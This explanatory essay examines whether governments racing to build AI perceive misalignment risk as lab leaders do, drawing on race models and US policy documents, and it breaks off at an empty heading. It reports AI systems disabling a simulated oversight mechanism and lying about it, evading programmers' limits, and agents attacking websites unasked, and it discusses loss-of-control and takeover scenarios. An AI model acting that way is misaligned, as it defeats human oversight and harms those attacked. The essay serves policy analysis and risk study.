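# Do states racing to build advanced AI see misalignment risk as AI lab leaders do?

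## What did the first AI race models assume that the racers know?

An AI race is a competition among companies or states to build the most advanced artificial intelligence before their rivals do. The main contestants are the United States and China, which produced almost nine in ten of the notable AI models of 2024, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment with more than 100 expert contributors. Some researchers and some leaders of the top AI companies warn that a sufficiently capable system could escape human control and that haste makes this more likely. Many governments also have reason to hurry because they now consider AI economically and strategically important. The same report notes that a country may give up safety measures for speed, particularly if it thinks other countries are not taking comparable measures.

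The first mathematical models of the AI race assumed that every racer knows exactly how much risk it takes by cutting corners. That may be true of some company heads. Whether it is true of the governments, armed forces and intelligence services of the United States and China is a separate question. The answer matters in practice because a state that doesn't see the danger will react differently to warnings, accidents and offers of a deal than a state that sees it and races anyway.

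### Misalignment, misuse and loss of control

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a small example in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a video game, and the coin always lay in the same place during training. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned to go there rather than to get the coin. In more worrying laboratory cases, researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", and the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about having done so.

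Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system as a tool, such as a criminal who has a chatbot write malicious software. The system does what its user wants, and the user is the source of the harm. Screening customers and guarding the system against theft help prevent misuse, but they do little to stop a system from causing harm when its own developers are using it carefully.

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The cause that most worries researchers is misalignment, but somebody could also deliberately instruct a system to evade control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, add malfunctions as another cause. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Some consider it implausible, while others think it could end in human extinction.

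Stix and colleagues looked for an agreed definition of "loss of control" and found none. Some definitions require that there be no clear path to regaining control, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily imply that the loss is irreversible. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal covers a system that merely operates beyond the scope its designers intended. In American defence documents, the phrase can mean that an enemy has taken over an autonomous or nuclear weapon, and in aviation, that an aircraft has left its flight path. This matters for working out what a government believes, because an official who warns about "loss of control" may be thinking of hackers or a faulty drone.

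### The model of 2013

The first well-known mathematical treatment of an AI race was *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman at the University of Oxford. They built a race model, meaning a game in which rivals choose how much safety to give up in order to finish first. They then looked for its Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own. An equilibrium need not be good for any of the players.

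In the model, n teams race to build AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random from between 0 and μ (the Greek letter mu), with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first.

Once a team wins, the outcome depends only on that team's precautions. Its system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its system works, 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's system works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. Here e stands for enmity, or how bad a rival's success is. When e = 0, a team does not care who wins, and when e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

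The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with recklessness. Dropping all precautions can add at most 1 to a team's score, which is a large advantage if capabilities differ by at most 1 but a small one if they can differ by 20.

Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, its own included. All teams are then in the same position, all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team consider shaving a sliver, ε, off its precautions. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, because the winner's system works with probability s, and in that case the team gets 1 instead of 1 − e. Against this stands a cost: in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. The team stops cutting when gain and cost are equal:

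(ε/μ) × s × e = ε × (1/n), which gives s = μ/(en).

If μ is as large as en or larger, the teams take full precautions and the risk is zero.

If two teams (n = 2) are at full enmity (e = 1) and their capabilities range from 0 to 1 (μ = 1), each chooses a safety level of s = 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. Neither team benefits from changing its safety level alone. A team that cuts its safety from 0.50 to 0.49 raises its chance of winning by one percentage point, and since a win is worth 0.5 to it, it gains 0.005. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, the risk of disaster rises by one percentage point, so it loses 0.005.

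Both teams would be better off if they could commit to full precautions. Each would then have an even chance of winning and no risk of disaster, for an expected payoff of 0.5. In equilibrium, each expects 0.25. Competition alone can produce a 50% chance of disaster, even when neither team is foolish or deceived. With five teams instead of two, the chance of disaster rises to 80%. With two teams, halving the enmity to 0.5 removes the risk.

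### Why knowing more can make the race worse

Armstrong and colleagues then let each team learn its own capability, and later every other team's as well. The danger goes up, which they call surprising. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
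| 2 teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes fewer precautions the weaker it is, because a weaker team can hope to win only by taking more risk. In the first race of the table, a team with capability x chooses safety x/2. Even the strongest possible team therefore chooses only 0.5, the level that every team chose when none knew its own capability.

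When all capabilities are public, the leader keeps its precautions low enough that the runner-up has no incentive to try to overtake it. That level is the gap between their capabilities divided by e, the enmity between the racers, so a leader with a larger lead takes more precautions. At full enmity (e = 1), a leader who is ahead by 0.1 takes precautions of only 0.1 and causes a disaster nine times in ten.

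It is less certain how widely this finding applies. In the journal version of their paper, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) added the condition that the results should first persist in more realistic models, and they have persisted only in part. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, rebuilt the game with two states as the players and added luck, so that a lead improves a state's odds without guaranteeing victory. Complete ignorance was still at least as safe as private knowledge. But public knowledge was safer than private knowledge unless small leads were close to decisive, because states that discover a wide gap between them compete less. Secrecy also has a drawback that a one-shot game cannot capture. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, found in a model of two firms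 that hidden capabilities make limits on the speed of development harder to sustain.

### The one thing that every racer knows

In all of these comparisons, "information" means information about capabilities. The teams in the 2013 model always know the danger. Each team directly chooses s, the probability that its system will work. The model has no separate variable for the team's belief about that probability, so a team cannot believe that s is 0.9 when it is really 0.5. Each team can also count on its rivals to make the same calculation from the same numbers.

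The no-information case oddly assumes that researchers who cannot tell whether their project will succeed know exactly how likely it is to end in disaster. Armstrong and colleagues defend the case as close to real life because AI researchers know what resources they have but not how hard AI is or which routes lead to it. Their paper mentions uncertainty about the risk only once, in a footnote listing possible refinements, which include "uncertainty about the safety levels and the ultimate outcomes".

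This assumption is a defensible simplification because it lets the models isolate one cause, competition, and show that it is enough. But it doesn't describe anyone perfectly, including lab leaders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid particular harmful behaviours, and *s* is more or less such an assurance. The assumption is therefore best read loosely, to mean that the racers take the danger seriously and are not badly wrong about its size.

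Later models have mostly kept this assumption. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' game, states may not know each other's capabilities or their own, but each still picks its probability of a successful outcome. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) also has countries as players, but lets them choose only between pausing and racing, and gives racing a fixed 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure both sides share.

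The 2013 result that more information makes races more dangerous concerns knowledge of who is ahead, so it is not an argument against warning governments about misalignment. The model never varies what the teams know about the hazard, and the effect of a mistaken belief about it needs a separate calculation. Armstrong and colleagues also meant the model to cover states, at least in part. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) treats the players as firms, but Armstrong and colleagues write of "teams" throughout, and they suggest lowering enmity by building trust "between nations and groups". It is therefore fair to ask whether states know what the model assumes they know.

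Students of international politics have long complained that most game theory takes the players' preferences and perceptions of each other as given, even though these drive what happens in a game. Snyder, in *Robert Jervis* (2000), describes this as a recurring point in the work of Jervis, a political scientist who spent much of his career studying how leaders misread their situation. Jervis also argued that decision-makers tend to see what they expect to see. A defence ministry that has spent decades expecting danger from foreign rivals may well interpret a new danger as another foreign threat.

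### Three ways for a state to stand towards the risk

A state that races could be in any of three conditions.

The risk may be unrecognised, meaning that the state does not see misalignment as a distinct danger. Its officials may still worry a great deal about other AI risks, such as terrorists using chatbots, the theft of valuable models, or targeting software that mistakes a bus for a tank. But they have not considered that a system could work very well and still pursue something nobody asked for.

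Officials may instead discount the risk, meaning that they have heard the warning but give it much less weight than the lab leaders who issue it. They can have sensible reasons for this, since experts are divided, the people who warn of the danger are often selling the product, and governments hear predictions of disaster from many sources. The term "discount" does not imply that either group is right.

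Or the state may accept the risk. It takes the danger about as seriously as the worried lab leaders do, but races because it fears losing the race more. This is the only kind of racer in the 2013 model. High enmity makes its behaviour rational, as in the example of the two teams that settle on a 50% chance of disaster. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how this might look in government, with officials who tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control because falling behind a rival seems unacceptable.

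"The state" is a simplification, since a president, an army staff and a technical agency can be in different conditions at the same time, and a single frightening week can move any of them from one condition to another. The conditions can also be hard to tell apart from outside, especially discounted and accepted risk, because a state races in all three. The difference between those two should show in precautions that don't slow a country down much, such as research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) or reliable ways to shut a system off. A state that accepts the risk has good reason to fund these precautions, while one that discounts it will spend the money elsewhere.

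### How to tell what a state believes

A government's beliefs can't be observed directly, so the evidence has to come from what it does and says. Scholars of international security have worked for decades on a similar problem, how to infer a rival's intentions. They start from the premise that an action requiring no sacrifice, usually called "cheap talk", tells an observer little, because sincere and insincere actors can both take it. Jervis distinguished signals, which anyone can send, from indices, which require too much sacrifice or are too much part of an actor's nature to fake. The same logic applies to beliefs about a technology, since a government has little reason to pay for protection against a danger it doesn't believe in.

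Speeches are the weakest evidence. An official may play up a danger to justify a budget or to slow a rival, and may play it down to reassure investors. Emery-Xu and colleagues recall that in 1957, during the missile race, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev declared that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", but by 1961 the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles and the United States had 40. A leader who accurately describes misalignment, as a system acting against its makers' wishes, has at least heard of it, which counts against unrecognised risk. But the description does almost nothing to show whether the leader discounts the risk or accepts it, because a leader could say the same thing in either case.

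Rules and spending are better evidence of a government's views than most speeches. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, in a 2023 brief for CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, sort costly signals about AI by when the sender incurs the cost. A government can tie its hands with a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, which makes some speeches credible. It can incur costs at the outset, for instance through licensing requirements or large testing facilities. It can take on later costs, such as continuing checks on how data centres use AI chips. It can also make investments that it may recoup over time, such as in AI models whose workings people can understand.

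The cost of a measure does not by itself show its purpose. A rule that a human must approve every strike could come from fear of misalignment, distrust of buggy software, or a general's wish to stay in command. The wording can help identify the motive. A rule that requires developers to test whether a system evades its own developers is aimed at misalignment, while one that covers only weapons recipes and stolen models is aimed at misuse. A funded law in force is also much stronger evidence of a government's views than a bill proposed by two senators. Spending on a measure should be compared with what the same government spends on winning the race, since a sum that sounds large may be tiny by comparison.

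Evidence of how officials behave when tested is the hardest to obtain. The test can be a real incident, in which an AI system does something its developers forbade, or an exercise in which officials must decide under time pressure. Officials who are considering misalignment will want to know what the system was doing and whether similar systems should stop running, while those who aren't will look for a hacker or a careless engineer. Exercises provide weaker evidence than real incidents because the players know that nothing is at stake and often aren't the people who would make the real decisions.

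Observers can also misjudge a state's intentions. Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study how American leaders under Presidents Carter and Reagan judged Soviet intentions, and how British leaders judged Nazi Germany's. The cases fit poorly with the theory that leaders attend to costly actions. Leaders often overlooked costly actions that conflicted with what they already believed, and gave more weight to vivid impressions, especially from personal meetings. Intelligence agencies tended to rely on counting weapons, which they had the expertise to do. Anyone trying to infer governments' views on AI could make the same errors. They may remember a president's striking remark and overlook a clause in a procurement rule, even if the clause is better evidence.

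Armed forces and intelligence services record much of their thinking in classified documents, so their public silence about misalignment is weak evidence that they have never considered it. The silence is stronger evidence when an agency has published at length on the dangers of AI and left out misalignment where it would obviously belong.

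## Did lab leaders know the danger and race anyway?

Several leaders of the top American AI companies wrote about the danger before they had any products to sell. In February 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That December he co-founded OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT.

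### The record before 2026

Emails among OpenAI's founders became public through lawsuits that Elon Musk, one of those founders, brought against the company from 2024 onwards. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, Demis Hassabis's London lab, the year before. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, worried that if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything the lab did could help an unscrupulous group build the unsafe kind. The 2013 race model starts from the same premise, that precautions slow a team down.

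The founders also cared who won, which is enmity in the model's terms. In September 2017 Sutskever and Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, told Musk that they shared his fear of Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most kinds of intellectual work.

Private emails are better evidence of what lab leaders believed than speeches are, since the writers weren't addressing regulators or the public. Still, Altman may have exaggerated his concern in his 2015 emails to Musk, because he wanted Musk's support and Musk was already known for fearing AI.

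In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote that it was worried about "late-stage AGI development becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that shared compatible values and came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. A team that means this has zero enmity towards a careful rival, and in the 2013 model teams with zero enmity take full precautions. But OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements.

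In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The signatories included Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI and co-founded a competitor, Anthropic. In March, Musk had signed an open letter asking all labs to pause the training of the most powerful systems for at least six months, and had incorporated his own AI company, xAI.

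Some lab leaders have estimated the danger. Amodei said on a podcast in October 2023 that the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation might be 10% to 25%, and in September 2025 he gave 25% for things going "really, really badly". Musk said in March 2024 that the chance of AI ending humanity was about 10% or 20%. Hassabis has declined to give a figure but doesn't regard the risk as negligible. These estimates don't all measure the same thing. Amodei's first, for example, included misuse and conflict between nations as well as misaligned models. They are rough guesses, but people with no company to promote have made similar ones. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome (Fortune, 2026). The typical answer was 10% when the question was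 specifically about humanity losing control of advanced AI.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

Most of these warnings did not include a plan to slow down. In 2023, Amodei thought slowing down made little sense because models were still too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. By the summer of 2026, AI had begun to speed up AI research, and groups of AI agents had attacked websites that nobody had told them to attack.

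In late July, employees of the leading labs published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means agreed or imposed limits on how fast the most advanced AI develops. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (thezvi, 2026) reproduces the letter, in which the signatories warned that capabilities could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but did not ask it to slow anyone down now.

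A copy of the signatory list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) shows 1,134 signatories on 28 July, 267 of them anonymous, and the total later passed 1,300. thezvi relayed a count that put signatories at 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google, including DeepMind, with xAI conspicuously missing. Those shares are small, but employees can have many reasons for not signing a public letter. The signatories' seniority is more informative. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* lists among them OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founders Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Ben Mann.

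In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of that within a decade at more than 10%. In *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, Oreskovic (2026) reports this exchange and an interview in which Altman called a 10% risk of catastrophe unacceptable. Altman also said that labs could not push capabilities much further without progress on alignment and on understanding what a model is doing. He had told his staff that week that OpenAI might slow down, possibly together with other labs.

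On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, each lab would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments where competition law stands in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Altman wrote the same day that he agreed and that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, and that Musk posted "Dario is right".

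Altman and Amodei addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September, a day after President Trump told the UN that the United States rejects global regulation of AI. Amodei said that poorly managed AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole" (ABC News, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*, 2026). Altman told the Council that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, 2026).

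On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people. To pass each limit, a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own scores and offered to work together, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. By then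 the two companies were arguing about how to measure a limit, and neither disputed that there should be one.

### Rivals as the reason to continue

The leaders' main reason for building a technology they fear is that someone worse will build it otherwise, which meant Google in 2015 and usually means China in 2026. Amodei wrote in September that not building AI "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", giving as his first reason that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Altman and Brockman also wrote, in the same statement that proposed limits, that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Their reasons in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* include the benefits to science and medicine and the growing stake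 that countries have in the most capable systems. Amodei also gives medical reasons, which are personal because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

The argument about rivals makes two claims, which the 2013 model helps to separate. One is that the rival is more careless, and the other is that the rival's success would be bad in itself. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes the passage in which Amodei makes both. Amodei expects projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party to take chances with alignment that, he says, American companies take care to avoid. He adds that if those projects came through safely, China could still "militarily dominate democracies".

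Either enmity toward a rival or a belief that the rival's system is less safe can be enough to make a lab leader prefer to win. In the model, winning is worth a team's own safety level s, and a rival's win is worth the rival's safety level multiplied by 1 minus the enmity. Suppose a lab leader thinks their own system has a 25% chance of causing a disaster, so s = 0.75. If the rival's system were perfectly safe, the leader would still prefer to win whenever enmity is above 0.25, because the rival's victory would then be worth less than 0.75. If the rival's safety level were only 0.6, the leader would prefer to win even with no enmity. A person can therefore sincerely believe in a one-in-four chance of disaster and still think it right to race. This comparison leaves out that one team's racing makes the other cut its precautions too, which is how the model ends in disaster.

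Amodei's view on slowing down also resembles the model. As Bauschard summarises it, companies in democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects. Similarly, when all capabilities are public in the 2013 game, a leader at full enmity uses all of its lead for safety, but no more.

Bauschard argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that it would remain an obedient weapon if China had it. The criticism is only partly fair, since Amodei mentions Chinese alignment risks before obedient drones. A better objection is that every lab can believe its rivals are less careful, and they can't all be right. OpenAI's founders raced against Hassabis, who later signed the same statement on extinction as Altman. At the Security Council, Amodei said that Anthropic believed it had the best record in the industry for preventing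 these risks.

Competition also discourages any lab from stopping alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing agreement among American developers that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no lab can risk slowing down first. In their letter, the employees applied the same reasoning to countries.

### Leaders who dismissed the danger

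Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025, told the *Wall Street Journal* in October 2024 that the idea of AI as an existential threat was "complete B.S." Ignorance of the technology can't explain his view, since he shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who became leading voices of alarm. He argued that AI systems at the time were less intelligent than a cat and that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. The cat comparison looks much weaker after the cyberattacks by AI agents in 2026. His point about desire holds up better, but it misses much of what worries alignment researchers. An agent with no wish to dominate may still resist interference that would stop it finishing its task. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was less dismissive than LeCun, writing in July 2025 that superintelligence would raise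 "novel safety concerns".

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips the labs use. In June 2025 he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI, and accused him of believing that AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Huang is more a supplier than a competitor in the AI race, but his opinion matters in Washington and Beijing because both governments care about Nvidia's chips.

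Heads of Chinese labs have said much less about losing control of AI. Robin Li, who runs the search company Baidu, said in May 2024 that AI was progressing more slowly than he wanted and that AGI was more than ten years away. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described a path that ends with AI improving itself and surpassing people, which he treated mainly as an opportunity. Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, was more pessimistic at a conference that November, but his main worry was jobs.

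Chinese companies have signed safety commitments that suggest some concern. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu, a Beijing lab, joined OpenAI, Google and others in promising not to develop a model at all if they could not keep its risks below agreed thresholds. That December, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, made safety commitments to a domestic industry body, mostly about testing, data security and transparency. These commitments are much weaker evidence than OpenAI's founding emails that the people in charge feared their own product. Chinese executives may have such fears but keep them private, since they have less freedom than Altman or Amodei to alarm the public.

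### The objection from self-interest

Many critics think the warnings are good for business. A company that calls its product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Strict rules may burden small competitors more than large ones, and a slowdown helps whoever is ahead when it begins. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for pacing. The company was also preparing to go public and talking of a market worth $30 trillion. Quartz described an earlier Amodei essay, published in January 2026, as a "positioning statement". His proposals would also help Anthropic in other ways. He asked Washington to waive competition law so that rivals could discuss safety, and he asked it not to sell advanced chips to China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) describes the chip request and the angry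 Chinese response.

The objection is a strong reason not to let companies write their own rules, which is Karpf's main concern, but a weaker argument that the leaders don't believe what they say. Altman wrote his 2015 blog post and emails before OpenAI had a product. Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early research agenda on how AI systems can go wrong, in 2016, when he worked at Google and Anthropic did not exist. Even his January essay contains a warning that is hard to read as advertising. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him naming AI companies as "the next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments, because they control large data centres and could influence many millions of users.

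Some of those giving warnings have also made sacrifices. Coxon gave up his job. Current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in a 2024 letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking about "serious risks", according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost" by its own account. Anthropic gives its outside evaluators desks, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead, although outsiders can't easily check how much.

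These sacrifices are small compared with the effort the companies put into winning. ABC News noted that OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models within days of calling for pacing. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published two days before Altman spoke at the Security Council, listed "building an automated AI researcher" among the company's main goals. OpenAI hopes to use that system to work on alignment, but it would also speed up the progress that the employees' letter warned about. This conduct is a reason to doubt that the companies will slow down much on their own, but it is only weak evidence that their leaders aren't afraid, because a frightened racer in the 2013 model behaves the same way.

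Companies can also profit from dismissing the danger. Nvidia earns more when the labs build faster, and Meta spent years giving away models that strict safety rules might have blocked. Anyone who rejects Amodei's view because of his commercial interest should reject Huang's for the same reason.

### How well "knowing racers" fits the labs

The description fits the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI well. It probably fits Hassabis too, though he has been less explicit about why he continues. Their proposals for shared limits are further evidence that they understand the danger. In the 2013 model, both teams do better if they can commit to full precautions, so a racer who understands the danger should want a binding agreement. A racer who thinks the danger is trivial would have little reason to ask for an agreement, except to protect a lead.

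The model fits less well on how much danger the leaders think they are accepting. Amodei rejects the idea that AI development is a gamble with fixed odds, and says that developers can make the risks "very small" with the right choices. This partly matches the model, in which teams also choose their own level of safety. But those teams know that competition will lower that level, and by how much. Amodei thinks that a careful leading company can instead raise its competitors' standards, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. Altman's position is less clear. He calls a 10% risk of catastrophe unacceptable and keeps building, so either he thinks that the present risk is well below 10%, or he is accepting a risk that he says nobody should accept.

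The description also doesn't cover the whole industry. LeCun discounted the risk while he was at Meta, and Huang still appeared to do so in 2025. The public statements of Chinese lab heads don't show whether they discount the danger or fear it in private. Even the American leaders who fit the description best have concluded that they can't slow the race by themselves. Amodei's second and third steps, for example, both depend on governments.

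## What does the United States government believe?

Altman and Amodei both want the US government's help in slowing the race, and their chances of getting it depend on which part of the government they ask. President Trump called the danger a hoax in September 2026, although two senators had included it in a draft law a year earlier. The executive branch has mostly discounted the risk since January 2025, and it has acted far more firmly against AI-assisted hacking than against misalignment. Congress has members in all three conditions.

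### The Biden administration's documents

In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents direct private industry, to order companies to tell the government when they trained very large AI models and to share the results of their safety tests. The executive order gave three examples of abilities that could make a model a serious risk. Two of them, powerful hacking and helping amateurs to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, are mainly about misuse. The third, "evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation", is hard to explain unless somebody in the administration had misalignment in mind. Companies also had to report any tests of whether a model could copy itself or spread.

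Biden's own concern may have come partly from a film. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI while at Camp David and found plenty more to worry about. The Cold War leaders Yarhi-Milo studied also gave vivid impressions more weight than they deserved.

A national security memorandum in October 2024 directed the AI Safety Institute, a new testing body in the Commerce Department, to seek voluntary tests of at least two leading models before their release. The tests were to cover hacking, weapons, and whether a model could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" or automate the development of other models that could. By 2026, AI that builds AI had become one of the lab employees' main fears.

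The Biden administration therefore recognised the risk. It is less clear how much weight the administration gave it, because the same memorandum pressed the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. The AI Safety Institute began with about $10 million, while the CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to subsidise American chip factories. The comparison is rough because chips have many uses besides AI, but a government that feared misalignment as much as Amodei does could easily have afforded a bigger institute. Biden's officials probably discounted the risk somewhat.

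### Vance, Sacks and the AI Action Plan

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. Three weeks later, in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", he said. He also suggested that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, the rules may be for the company's benefit. That October, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to capture its regulators. Both men treat the objection from self-interest as a reason to discount the warnings.

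In May 2025, however, Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario by a former OpenAI researcher and colleagues. In one of its two endings, a misaligned AI kills nearly everyone. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause, and Americans might then end up enslaved to Chinese-controlled AI. A state that accepts the risk would reason the same way. This was one answer in a long interview, but it shows that he recognised the risk, and it makes the Paris speech a poor guide to what he believes.

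The administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) quotes the plan's premise that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". To win, the administration wanted to remove regulations that slowed companies down. But it also wrote that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood", and recommended that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lead a research programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and on ways to control AI systems.

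The plan's stated reason for this was that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. A state that accepts the risk of misalignment would be expected to take such a cheap precaution, but so would a general who had never heard of misalignment and wanted dependable equipment. The plan also only recommended the programme and did not fund it. In June 2025 the Commerce Department had already renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons.

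### The order of 2 June 2026

Trump partly changed course in June 2026 with an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects government networks, measures how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can volunteer a model for assessment while they are still building it. If the model qualifies, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

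This definition keeps only one of the three dangers in Biden's order, hacking. The new order doesn't mention alignment or human control of AI. Its stated policy is to harden computer systems "against external threats" and to protect American inventions from theft by adversaries. One section directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers.

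A test of hacking ability has some value against misalignment, since a model that can't break into computers will struggle to escape from the one it runs on. But the test doesn't measure what a model tends to do unasked, which is what alignment concerns. A bigger problem is that the government's 30 days come shortly before release, when the developer may already have used the model internally for months. The OpenAI models that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July were internal, and no criminal customer had told them to.

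Klare lists three causes of the administration's change of mind. One is evidence that advanced models had got around their programmers' limits. Another is a dispute with Anthropic, which refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The third is Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding flaws in software that criminals or foreign spies could have used it to do serious harm. The first may well have made officials uneasy, but only the third explains why the order's threshold is about hacking.

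### What the release restrictions are for

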